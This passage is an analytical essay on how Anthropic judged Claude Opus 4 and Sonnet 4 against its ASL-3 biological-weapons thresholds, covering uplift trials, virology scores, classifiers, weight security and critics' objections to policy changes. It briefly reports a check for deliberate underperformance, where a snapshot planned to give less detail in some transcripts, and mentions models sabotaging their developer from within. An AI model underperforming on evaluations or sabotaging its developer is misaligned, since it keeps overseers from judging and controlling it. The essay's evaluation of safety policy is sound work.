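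The standard-error reading is hard to believe, which helps Anthropic. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points means a standard deviation of 39. On a scale from 0 to 100, a group that averages 25% can only vary that much if nearly everyone scores close to zero or full marks. A rubric that gives credit for each key step is unlikely to produce that pattern. This assumes the scale runs from 0 to 100, which Anthropic did not state.

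Anthropic did not publish the group sizes for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials. If each group again had about nine people, then under the standard-deviation reading the upper end of the interval would be about 2.85 for the outside participants and 2.78 for the employees. That would put the model almost exactly on the line that Anthropic later decided Opus 4 was too close to. In that case, either Anthropic became more cautious between the two decisions, or it used the ratio in February without allowing for error in it.

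None of these intervals accounts for grading mistakes or for the difference between the tested version of a model and the one Anthropic released.

### The virology tasks and the choice of bound

The weakest evidence on Sonnet 4 comes from the long-form virology tasks. Anthropic now had two of these tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and the research company Signature Science, and kept the February bounds of 50% and 80%.

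Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 on one task and 0.635 on the other, above the rule-out bound on both. Anthropic said it believed the model "remains below our rule-in threshold". That is true, but the policy calls for evidence that a model lacks the capability, and scores between the two thresholds don't provide it.

Anthropic has a partial defence. A middling score calls for more evaluation, and Anthropic also ran the uplift trial and the expert red-teaming. The scoring method also tended to raise the models' scores. Anthropic labelled the figures "max of 5" for one task and "pass@5" for the other, which usually mean the best of five attempts and at least one success in five. A stricter method might well have put Sonnet 4's 0.55 below the bound. If Anthropic believed that, it could have published the stricter score or set a bound that suited the method it used.

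The most alarming result in the card was Opus 4's score of 0.83 on the first task. That is above the 80% rule-in bound, so by the published thresholds it indicates ASL-3 capability. Anthropic said only that Opus 4's higher performance on both tasks made it more concerned. It may have been right to hold back, since success formally requires completing every subtask and 0.83 falls short of that. But then the purpose of the 80% bound is unclear. A critic could argue that Anthropic had already ruled the capability in and that "cannot rule out" understated the finding.

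On the second task the models were much closer, at 0.720 and 0.635, and both were in the undecided zone.

The scores are also hard to reconcile with the February card, in which Anthropic reported 69.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the long-form test, higher than either of Sonnet 4's scores. But in May Anthropic described Sonnet 4 as slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both statements can be true if Anthropic changed the tasks or the scoring in the meantime, but it did not explain how the old figure relates to the new ones.

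Testers also had to try different versions of the models to get their best performance. On the first task, the finished models, which had safety training, did better than the versions without it. On the second, Sonnet 4 refused part of the work, so for that part Anthropic used a version trained to help without refusing. The published scores for the second task are the highest that any snapshot reached.

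Anthropic also sampled transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests to check whether Opus 4 was holding back on purpose. It found no sign that the model was hiding its abilities to avoid stronger safeguards. In one biological test, however, the version trained not to refuse planned to give less detail for safety reasons in about 2% of the transcripts with extended thinking. This would hardly change a score, but Anthropic conceded that a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe what it is doing.

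### Tests that did not separate the models

The other automated tests do little to explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently. On the weapons-knowledge test, each model gave better answers than the experts to 17 of the 33 questions, ten fewer than the threshold. If a model needs this knowledge to help an attacker, the result supports clearing Opus 4 as much as Sonnet 4. Anthropic called both scores well below the threshold of concern, but it also considered the test unreliable because humans grade it, and it did not treat the result as decisive for Opus 4.

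For the virology questions with images, Anthropic set the threshold at 22.1%, the average score of human experts. The questions are very hard. Ho and Berg explain that the experts were virologists who had internet access and were answering questions in their own specialities. Both Claude 4 models scored above the threshold, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, and Anthropic declared the test saturated.

"Saturated" has two meanings here. Ho and Berg counted this test as the one common public biology benchmark that models had not yet saturated, because their scores were still far from perfect. Anthropic meant that every recent model had passed the human baseline, so the test could no longer clear any of them. Ho and Berg also thought it gave better evidence about real biological risk than LAB-Bench, because it targets practical know-how that people rarely write down. In Sonnet 4's favour, it scored lower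 than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Opus 4 scored slightly higher.

On LAB-Bench, Opus 4 reached or exceeded human level on protocols, sequences and cloning. It missed the threshold only because it remained well below human level on reading scientific figures. Sonnet 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in protocols, sequences and cloning. Ho and Berg question how much the protocol task reveals, because the model has to find errors that the test's designers planted in published protocols, and a real attacker could look up the correct version.

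Anthropic also reported a SecureBio test of whether models could evade companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders, but did not list it among its ASL-3 tests. To reach the threshold, a model had to succeed completely for at least one of ten pathogens. Every model met some of the requirements, but none met them all in the same attempt, so this test did not distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 either.

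### What the experts found

Outside the uplift trial, the models differed most clearly in long conversations with testers. Anthropic reported that Deloitte's specialists, who repeated their red-teaming exercise from February, found substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. They found that Sonnet 4 performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. Several outside partners said that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

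This evidence is important because experts can notice things that a score misses, such as whether a model recovers when a user misunderstands it. It is also the hardest evidence for outsiders to check, because Anthropic published neither the experts' reports nor the scale they used, and there is no agreed threshold for "substantially increased risk".

In February, Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's critical errors "would have prevented real-world success". In May, it wrote that the errors of both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 would have prevented success "for many actors", which leaves open the possibility that some people could succeed.

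### Ruling out the level above

Because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, it also had to show that the model did not need ASL-4, the level for models that could help state programmes. Anthropic used a separate set of tests for this and said it could confidently rule out ASL-4.

The evidence was weaker than that confidence suggests. SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, had no clear threshold. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41 and Sonnet 4 0.37. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 0.10, far below all three models' scores. Anthropic took the similarity between the old and new models' scores as weak evidence that capabilities had not jumped.

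All the models scored clearly below the rule-out bound on four of six computational biology tasks developed with the company Faculty. On another, half of the outputs from the two new models were above the bound, and on the last a substantial number were. Anthropic discounted some of the high scores because models could find answers in published research instead of working them out. A single specialist then spent two days testing whether the models could help experts develop new threats, and found that Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without refusal training.

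The conclusion is still probably right. A model that had not clearly reached the threshold for helping beginners was unlikely to have reached the threshold for helping state programmes. The specialist's finding is also consistent with the scores.

### What changed between the two cards

Anthropic made several changes to how it measured or judged the models between February and May, and any account of the trend has to allow for them.

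- Deloitte updated its rubric for the uplift trial. Under the new version Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift fell from about 2.1× to 1.53×.
- Anthropic no longer mentioned two guides to the participants' average scores: 80% had indicated ASL-3 capability, and below 50% had suggested that several key steps were wrong.
- The bar for the virology questions with images changed from consistent expert-level performance in every subfield to the experts' overall average.
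- LAB-Bench returned with its old threshold, although Anthropic had retired it as a rule-out test in February.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the weapons-knowledge questions went from 17 to 18 of 33.

The new rubric matters most because Anthropic kept the 2.8× limit even though the same plans now produced a much lower ratio. If the February rubric would have raised every model's uplift by the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5× and Sonnet 4 about 2.3×. These figures are again the author's arithmetic, and nothing published shows that the change was proportional. But they suggest that Opus 4 might have been over the limit under the February rubric instead of just under it. That makes Anthropic's refusal to clear Opus 4 look wiser and Sonnet 4's margin look smaller.

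Anthropic's old guidelines for average scores, which it had dropped, would have supported its decision. The Opus 4 group averaged 63%, above the 50% mark, and the Sonnet 4 group averaged 42%, below it. The comparison is only rough because the 50% mark applied to the earlier rubric.

The new threshold for the image questions is easier for a model to reach, so the test is less able to clear one. That change worked against Anthropic's own models. The return of LAB-Bench would have worked in their favor, but Anthropic drew no conclusion from the result. The extra point on the knowledge questions is trivial, though it shows that a count of correct answers can shift by one between two reports on the same model. Together, the changes don't look like an attempt to reach a particular answer, but because of them, scores for the same test often can't be compared between the two cards.

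### How strong was the case for Sonnet 4?

The best argument for leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 is that several kinds of evidence agreed. People using it gained less than people using Opus 4, the red-teamers ranked it clearly lower, and it did no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two of the knowledge tests. The difference between the models in the uplift trial was fairly large, at 21 percentage points. If "±" is a standard deviation, the approximate 95% interval is 10 to 32 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

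However, the trial participants used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic said was "likely less capable" than the released model. Anthropic called the results initial and planned further testing, which it did not expect to change its determination. That expectation is plausible, because the released model would have had to raise the average score from 42% to 70% to reach the 2.8× limit. But Anthropic had already treated Opus 4's 63% as too close to that limit, and it is unknown how far above 42% a score could have been and still been accepted. In February, Anthropic had at least compared the final model's automated scores with those of the snapshot in the trial, but it reported no such check for Sonnet 4.

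The trial gave the strongest evidence for clearing Sonnet 4, but Anthropic thought the trial had probably understated the model's ability. The virology tasks used stronger versions of the model, and their results did not clear it.

Much of the remaining case for Sonnet 4 relied on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic argued that Sonnet 4 was only modestly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in February it had pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed much like Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each comparison is reasonable, but a series of small improvements can cross a threshold without any one of them looking large. Anthropic recognised this danger when it declined to treat the creative biology questions as strong evidence against ASL-4, because comparing each model with the last can have a "frog-boiling effect". The same caution applies to ruling out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.

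Outsiders also couldn't see all the evidence, because Anthropic again withheld some CBRN thresholds and results. The unpublished results may support clearing Sonnet 4 more strongly than the published ones do. The US and UK government institutes tested Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic reported no such testing in the system card for Sonnet 4, the model it had to prove safe enough for ordinary safeguards.

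## Turning on ASL-3 protections as a precaution

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. It was still testing the model, and in the system card it called the release under ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action".

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could not release Opus 4 under ASL-2 without showing that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Without that showing, it could keep testing the model or release it under ASL-3. Using ASL-3 was therefore less voluntary than Anthropic suggested when it said that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" by using a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. Its voluntary decision came some weeks earlier, when it chose to have the protections ready.

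### Why Anthropic prepared early

Anthropic gave two reasons for that decision in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report it published with the release. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it wanted to be able to apply the protections before a model required them. It also expected to need to refine them through use and wanted to start early. It therefore chose to protect its "next, most advanced model" even if it had not yet established a need. Anthropic added that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold.

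Being ready also had commercial value. Because the ASL-3 protections were in place, Anthropic could sell Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Otherwise, it would have had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance, or hold the model back until it finished testing. "We really don't want to impact customers," Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME earlier in May, as Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025). Claude's annualized revenue was then more than $2 billion. Anthropic argues that the policy works partly because of this commercial pressure, since a company that is late with its safeguards may lose customers.

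The order of events limits what outsiders can learn from the ASL-3 label. Anthropic planned the protections before it had the final test results for Opus 4, and it did not say whether it would have dropped the plan if the results had shown that the model didn't need them.

Kaplan was concerned that Opus 4 might help a novice terrorist, someone like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. When Anthropic is unsure whether it can rule that out, he said, "we want to bias towards caution". He told Perrigo that the model was close enough that "we can't rule it out", though the company was not claiming to know that it was risky.

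More alarmingly, he also said that a person could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". The word "might" keeps this consistent with the official position. But Anthropic mentioned its probabilistic model in the system card without giving a probability, so readers of the interview could not tell whether "might" meant one chance in three or one in ten thousand.

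### What the protections added

The main new safeguard on users' conversations was a set of classifiers, separate language models that block a narrow class of weapons-related content in real time. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into prohibited uses, uses that may be legitimate but relate to the danger, and uses that are clearly fine, then generated artificial examples of each. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

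Anthropic supplemented the classifiers with slower monitoring, which could not stop a conversation but could detect what the classifiers missed and count what they blocked by mistake. It also paid outside researchers to report weaknesses and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions for legitimate work.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must get a second person's approval, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are very large, a thief would have to either copy them out slowly or cause a conspicuous burst of traffic. Anthropic did not claim that these controls would stop a government that targeted the company specifically.

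Some evidence suggests that the classifiers worked on simple cases. The new safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran its biology-related test prompts. Across all the harmful single requests it tested, on subjects from cyber attacks to hate speech, the share of harmless responses rose from 98.43% to 98.76%. But these tests used single requests, and the protections mainly target long exchanges in which a model guides someone through many steps. Anthropic conceded that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect.

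### Two ways to be wrong

Protecting Opus 4 unnecessarily would cost Anthropic money and sometimes block legitimate users, but leaving a dangerous model unprotected might help someone kill a great many people. Kaplan pointed out that most kinds of terrorist attack might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

A simple calculation shows why the two mistakes do not call for equal proof. Protection is worth its cost when

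p × H > C

where p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, H is the harm the protections would be expected to prevent if it has, and C is what they cost. Anthropic published no such calculation. But suppose, purely for illustration, that the protections cost $100 million a year and would prevent an expected $10 billion of harm a year if the model were dangerous. They would then be worth having at any probability above 1%. H is much smaller than the damage from a pandemic, because it already allows for how likely anyone is to try and how likely the protections are to stop them. Protections that hardly work have a small H and are hard to justify however frightening the danger.

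The available estimates of C are rough but low. In *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* (2025), Mowshowitz guessed that the classifiers added about 1% to computing costs. A commenter on the post put it at about 4%, possibly 10%. An earlier research version had added 20% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the commenter assumed that Opus 4 cost two to five times as much to run, so a classifier of the same size would add proportionally less. Mowshowitz also asked for examples of harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked and received only a few, one of them from someone reading scientific documents.

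The protections may hinder biologists more than other users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier for Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, to block many fewer benign requests. Before the retraining, the classifier had evidently been blocking a good deal of ordinary science.

One of the two mistakes is also easier for Anthropic to correct. Mowshowitz argued that a company can always lower its security requirements later but can't always raise them in time. For example, if someone had stolen Opus 4's weights while they had only ASL-2 security, no later upgrade would have recovered them. He also thought that a company that never adopts too much security and then scales it back is probably adopting too little.

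Acting without proof that a model has crossed the threshold is therefore sound when there is real evidence that it might have, when the potential harm far outweighs the burden of the protections, and when the protections would do some good and can be withdrawn if they prove unnecessary. These conditions can be judged without an exact criterion. Someone who smells gas opens the windows before measuring the concentration. But because no test can reduce p to zero, the same reasoning could put every chatbot under ASL-3 if no evidence of danger were required. The evidence for Opus 4 was adequate. The virology scores, the uplift trial and the experts' reports all pointed towards more danger than before, though none proved that the model had passed CBRN-3.

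### Where precaution stops helping

This argument can't support leaving a model at ASL-2. The danger with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 was that they might need stronger protections than they had, so uncertainty about their abilities counted against Anthropic's decisions. A critic can therefore fully accept the Opus 4 decision and still reject the Sonnet 4 decision.

Anthropic was also inconsistent about how far Sonnet 4 was from danger. In the system card, it said the model's improvements "remained below" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern. In a footnote to the ASL-3 report, it made the stronger claim that the improvements "did not approach" those thresholds. The stronger claim is defensible for the uplift trial but harder to defend for the virology tasks, which had not ruled out the danger.

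Anthropic offered both models to the public, and Mowshowitz noted that anyone who found Opus 4's classifiers too annoying could switch to Sonnet 4. An attacker could do the same and would then face only the ASL-2 safeguards. The classifiers therefore block only the extra help that Opus 4 gives over Sonnet 4. That is how the policy should work if Sonnet 4 really was far below the threshold. Otherwise, attackers could avoid the stronger protections by using a model that may also have needed them.

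Anthropic could probably have used the classifiers on Sonnet 4 as well, since it had tested them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the launch. The relative cost would have been higher, because Sonnet 4 sold for a fifth of the price of Opus 4. By the commenter's reasoning, a classifier might have added about 20% to Sonnet 4's running costs, compared with 4% to 10% for Opus 4. Anthropic did not give this as a reason for its decision, and version 2.2 has no exception that allows it to cite cost in place of evidence that a model is safe.

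### What would have lifted the protections

When it announced the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic said it "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that the model "has not surpassed" the threshold. It said much the same in the ASL-3 report, and Kaplan told Perrigo that the company could return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model did not need such strict standards. In these statements, neither Anthropic nor Kaplan named a test, a score or a date by which the company would decide.

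The announcement's wording also doesn't match the policy. A model that "has not surpassed" a threshold may be only just below it, while the policy reserves ASL-2 for models that are sufficiently far below. The parts of the policy that cover assessment and deployment include no separate procedure for moving a model back down, so presumably Opus 4 would have had to pass the ordinary test for ASL-2. But a footnote makes this uncertain. In it, Anthropic considered a model that testing shows to be "just barely below" the threshold, and said that the Responsible Scaling Officer might limit further training until ASL-3 measures were in place. This seems to imply that the model itself could stay at ASL-2 in the meantime.

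Outsiders also couldn't work out the missing criterion from the published results. Anthropic had already declined to clear Opus 4 even though the uplift was within the company's own limit, so another result just under that limit would presumably not have been enough. Anthropic might have accepted a much lower uplift in a larger trial, or a finding that novices couldn't carry out a good written plan in a laboratory, but it didn't commit to accepting either.

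Anthropic had accepted a stricter rule for the safeguards themselves. The ASL-3 deployment standard requires it to "prespecify empirical evidence" showing that a protected system is operating within the accepted range of risk. Anthropic must also reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. For that review, it must consider whether the safeguards are suitable and properly implemented, but it does not have to determine whether the model needs them.

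Leaving the condition open did little harm while the protections stayed on, because the likely mistake was keeping protections that weren't needed, which was less harmful than lacking ones that were. It would have mattered much more if Anthropic had decided to remove them, because outsiders would have had no earlier commitment to compare the decision with.

Mowshowitz thought it likely that Anthropic would conclude that it did not need ASL-3 quite yet. He said in advance that this would be the system working as designed and no reason for anyone to become more reckless. Anthropic instead released the next version, Opus 4.1, under ASL-3 too, again "as a precautionary measure", according to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*. It judged that Opus 4.1 was not different enough from Opus 4 to require another full assessment, so whether the new model needed ASL-3 also remained unresolved.

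### The complaint that Anthropic was overcautious

Some observers thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* (2025), an article on the technology news site The Stack, argued that a close reading of the system card suggested the risks "remain low". It added that a cynic might wonder about the "marketing utility" of such warnings when there were more than 1,700 models to compete with, but it named no one who held this view.

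The article's evidence does not quite fit its conclusion. It relied partly on Anthropic's statement that the new models were still far from speeding up computational work on pathogen design. That finding came from the ASL-4 tests, which a model could fail and still be useful to a novice. The critical errors that the expert red-teamers found were more relevant evidence. But the article also reported that the red-teamers found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, which is hard to dismiss as low when the question is whether Anthropic could rule the danger out.

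The article also wrongly stated that Anthropic had classified the new models as "Level 3". Anthropic had applied ASL-3 only to Opus 4 and had not decided whether Opus 4 needed it. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) correctly reported that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold.

Named critics have accused Anthropic of seeking publicity over a later model, Claude Mythos. When the company restricted access to Mythos in 2026 because of its hacking abilities, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of using safety warnings as a marketing strategy, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic warns its new AI too dangerous*. He was not talking about the Opus 4 decision.

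The complaint has some force against Kaplan's remark about COVID, but less against the protections. The remark was bound to attract attention, and Anthropic published no figures to support it. The protections, however, cost Anthropic money and irritated some customers, and the company assigned 5.2% of its staff to security and related work. A company that only wanted publicity could have issued the warning without the controls. A writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, thought the release set "a reasonably high bar" for how one company might reduce the risks of such a model. Anthropic may well have welcomed the attention, but that does not affect whether its test results justified the protections.

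## Complaints that Anthropic changed its policy before the release, and its answers

Some critics objected mainly to changes in Anthropic's rules, rather than to how it read its test results. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a journalist accused it of abandoning a promise to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. The next day, a safety researcher pointed out that the company had loosened its ASL-3 security standard only eight days before announcing ASL-3 protections.

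### The promise to define ASL-4

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would define ASL-2 and ASL-3 straight away and "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, compared that commitment with the 14 May version of the policy, which was in force when Opus 4 came out. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, he reported that this version did not publicly define ASL-4. Yet Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and had announced that it did not need ASL-4.

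A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and referred him to the revision of October 2024. Under that revision, the levels stand for increasingly strict safety measures, and Anthropic doesn't have to define future levels in advance. Lovely also asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson, quoted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, denied that the policy could be "updated at any time" and said Anthropic had "a defined process" for changing it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

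The October 2024 revision did change what an ASL is, but Anthropic did not mention the promise in that revision's changelog. It recorded the end of the promise in the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, where it said it had decided "not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" (tests for the next level up) by the time it developed models at the current level. The change had been public for more than seven weeks when Opus 4 came out, but it was easy to miss. Lovely originally overlooked it in his article. He later added that a marked-up copy of the policy discussed the change, but that the main version-history page did not explicitly flag it. On that page, Anthropic did mention its replacement commitment to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

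Anthropic said it made the change because capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. Its own thresholds do not, as the misleading number in the name AI R&D-4 shows. But Anthropic could have kept the substance of the promise without discrete levels by committing to define tests for CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, before training a model that might reach CBRN-3.

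Evan Hubinger gave a different answer on LessWrong, in reply to a user who had repeated Lovely's claim. Hubinger leads Alignment Stress-Testing, the Anthropic team that reviews the company's capability reports, but says his comments do not represent Anthropic. He wrote, "This is false," and said that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both before release. The user apologised and retracted the post.

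Lovely replied in the same discussion that the 2023 promise covered more than thresholds, because it also included the words "Capabilities and warning sign evaluations defined before training ASL-3 models". He added a similar clarification to his article. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because "defining ASL-4" could mean describing a dangerous capability, designing the tests that would warn of it, or setting out the safeguards it requires.

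| What needed defining | What Anthropic promised in 2023 | What it had published in version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous capability | To define it before training ASL-3 models | Descriptions of CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| Tests that would warn of it | To define them before training ASL-3 models | No specific tests for CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, only a general preliminary check for AI research |
| The safeguards | Nothing explicit, beyond the general promise to "define ASL-4" | No full standard, only the aim of protecting the weights from state-level thieves |

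Hubinger was right about the capability and right that Anthropic had tested for it. Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-4 was enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. METR, which later reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, received the internal evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 did not pass its "ASL-4 Autonomy threshold".

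But other commenters pointed out that AI R&D-4 was a poor example, because it requires only a reasoned case about misaligned goals in addition to the ASL-3 security that Anthropic had just adopted. An Anthropic employee conceded that the terminology was confusing but maintained that the company had not dropped ASL-4, since both thresholds would require further protections. For AI R&D-4, that is true only because the threshold requires the reasoned case.

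Lovely was right about the tests. Anthropic ran ASL-4 evaluations on Opus 4, but it described them only in the system card released with the model, and the "creative biology" test had no clear threshold. Anthropic may have settled on the tests internally before it trained Opus 4, though outsiders had no way to know. If it did, it came closer to keeping its 2023 promise than Lovely's article suggests.

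Lovely's original wording, that the policy did not define ASL-4, is also correct under the spokesperson's meaning of ASL, because Anthropic left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards for CBRN-4 to "a future update". Anthropic's two defences therefore conflict. The spokesperson relied on the new meaning of ASL, under which ASL-4 was the part Anthropic had not written, but Hubinger's reply works better with the old meaning, under which an ASL also described a kind of model.

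Safeguards take time to build, so it matters when Anthropic specifies them. In version 2.2 Anthropic still promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold". This is a real deadline, but it can fall much later than the arrival of ASL-3. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, summarises the older policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. Until Anthropic describes those protections, neither its staff nor outsiders can judge how close it is to having to pause.

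### Had Anthropic reached ASL-3?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* suggested that Anthropic may not have technically broken the promise. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 as a precaution without determining that Opus 4 needed it, so perhaps it had not "reached" ASL-3.

This argument works if "reach" means that Anthropic had established that a model had the dangerous capability. But in 2023 Anthropic set a more precise deadline, promising to define the ASL-4 tests before it continued training "beyond when ASL-3 evaluations are triggered". A test designed as an early warning can be triggered before anyone has established that the model has the capability. Opus 4 exceeded the rule-in bound on one virology task, but that task was not part of the 2023 policy, so the result doesn't settle whether the old deadline had passed.

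The defence is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule of treating a model as past the threshold when it can't rule that out. It would be odd if the uncertainty that obliged Anthropic to add safeguards also excused it from preparing for the next level. Anthropic had withdrawn the promise in March, and neither the spokesperson nor Hubinger used this defence.

### The security change of 14 May

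The second complaint concerns theft of the model's weights by insiders. The main text of versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the policy lists "internal employees" among the potential thieves that ASL-3 security must guard against. A footnote limits which employees count, and Anthropic rewrote it on 14 May.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March) | Version 2.2 (14 May) |
|---|---|---|
| What ASL-3 must address | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk", from people without access to systems that process model weights |
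| What it need not address | Highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised | Any state-compromised insider, and any "sophisticated" insider |
| Who counts as sophisticated | Not defined | Anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access |

The new definition of "sophisticated" depends on access, not skill. A careless engineer with routine access to the weights counts as sophisticated, while an expert hacker in the accounts department may count as basic. The definitions also overlap, because an employee who has no access but could request it fits both "sophisticated" and "basic".

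Anthropic explained the change in the changelog. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's protections on almost any request, than through theft. It added that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the model did not significantly affect the risk. For AI R&D-4, its main concern was a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

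Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change the day after the release (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He welcomed the new protections but wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that a company can meet its requirements is not how safety policies should work.

He doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights" or how many employees could access those systems. If the phrase covers everyone who can work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, he thought, it could include a large share of the technical staff. He added that organised criminals, whom ASL-3 security must still stop, often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. A company that doesn't protect against its own engineers may therefore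 struggle to protect against someone who has taken over an engineer's account.

Greenblatt also disputed both of Anthropic's reasons, arguing that thieves might want the model for purposes unrelated to weapons and that it could then spread widely. This is a good answer to Anthropic's point about the small number of employees, because a single thief could post the weights online and give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic may still be right that a jailbreak is the more likely route, but its own policy requires protection against both jailbreaks and theft at CBRN-3.

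He argued that a model able to replace an entry-level AI researcher could speed up the work of whoever stole it, including less careful developers. ASL-3 security has to be adequate for every model below the ASL-4 threshold, which is very high for AI research. He was more sympathetic to Anthropic on weapons, and thought somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was not a big problem for the time being.

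### Did Anthropic lower the bar because it had missed it?

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic might have been breaking its policy before changing it. If Anthropic concluded before 14 May that it couldn't rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, it needed either security that met the older standard or equivalent interim measures. He asked why Anthropic would have changed the standard if it already met it.

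Greenblatt acknowledged several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the older standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or it might have found a gap in a late security review and closed it with interim measures. It might also have made its decision about Opus 4 after the amendment, in which case only the new standard applied. He hoped this was not the explanation, because Anthropic would then have decided no more than eight days before release. Outsiders don't know the date of the decision, so they can't tell which of these happened.

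The timing is suspicious but does not show a breach. Companies often discover that a requirement is impractical only when they try to meet it, and Greenblatt himself said that strong protection against insiders can slow research considerably. For example, a second person might have to inspect every command that an engineer runs on the weights. Anthropic adopted a milder form of this control, requiring a second person to approve access, so its security may cover some of the insiders that its policy now excludes. But the company can drop a control that goes beyond the policy without announcing a lower standard.

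Anthropic's main published answer is the explanation in the changelog. A staff member defended the amendment more directly in a separate LessWrong argument about whether people at the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power could steal the weights. Writing on Anthropic's behalf and calling the policy "our RSP", the staff member said this threat was out of scope and cited the May amendment. A critic called it an extreme stretch, though not wholly inconsistent with the text, to count nearly everyone at a computing supplier as an "insider", and suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for such suppliers. If the staff member's reading is right, the footnote excludes many people who don't work for Anthropic.

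Some readers took the episode as proof that the policy was only for show. Greenblatt disagreed, saying that Anthropic's employees do not see it that way. He did not expect clear, deliberate violations, but mainly because he thought the leadership would find a way around any requirement it could not meet. It could interpret a subjective criterion generously, edit the policy in a defensible way, or loosen it openly and point to competitors with weaker precautions. The policy already allows for the last option. In a footnote, Anthropic says it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent protections, but that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic did not give this as its reason for the May change.

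### Fixing a standard before the result is known

Both complaints resemble the criticism that Anthropic never said which results would rule out the need for ASL-3. In each case, critics wanted the company to commit to a standard before it knew whether meeting it would be inconvenient. Safety commitments give little assurance if the company can relax a security requirement shortly before it has to comply, or decide what counts as passing a safety test after seeing the score.

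The complaints about policy changes are easier to check because Anthropic published the old and new texts. Lovely could quote the 2023 promise, and anyone can compare the two footnotes on insiders to see what Anthropic removed. Anthropic published no such text about the margin it required of Claude Sonnet 4.

If Greenblatt is right about insiders, Opus 4's weights were less secure than the ASL-3 label had implied in March, but that would not affect Anthropic's assessment of what the model could do. The dispute over ASL-4 is more closely related to test results, because tests with bounds fixed in advance would have made it easier to check Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

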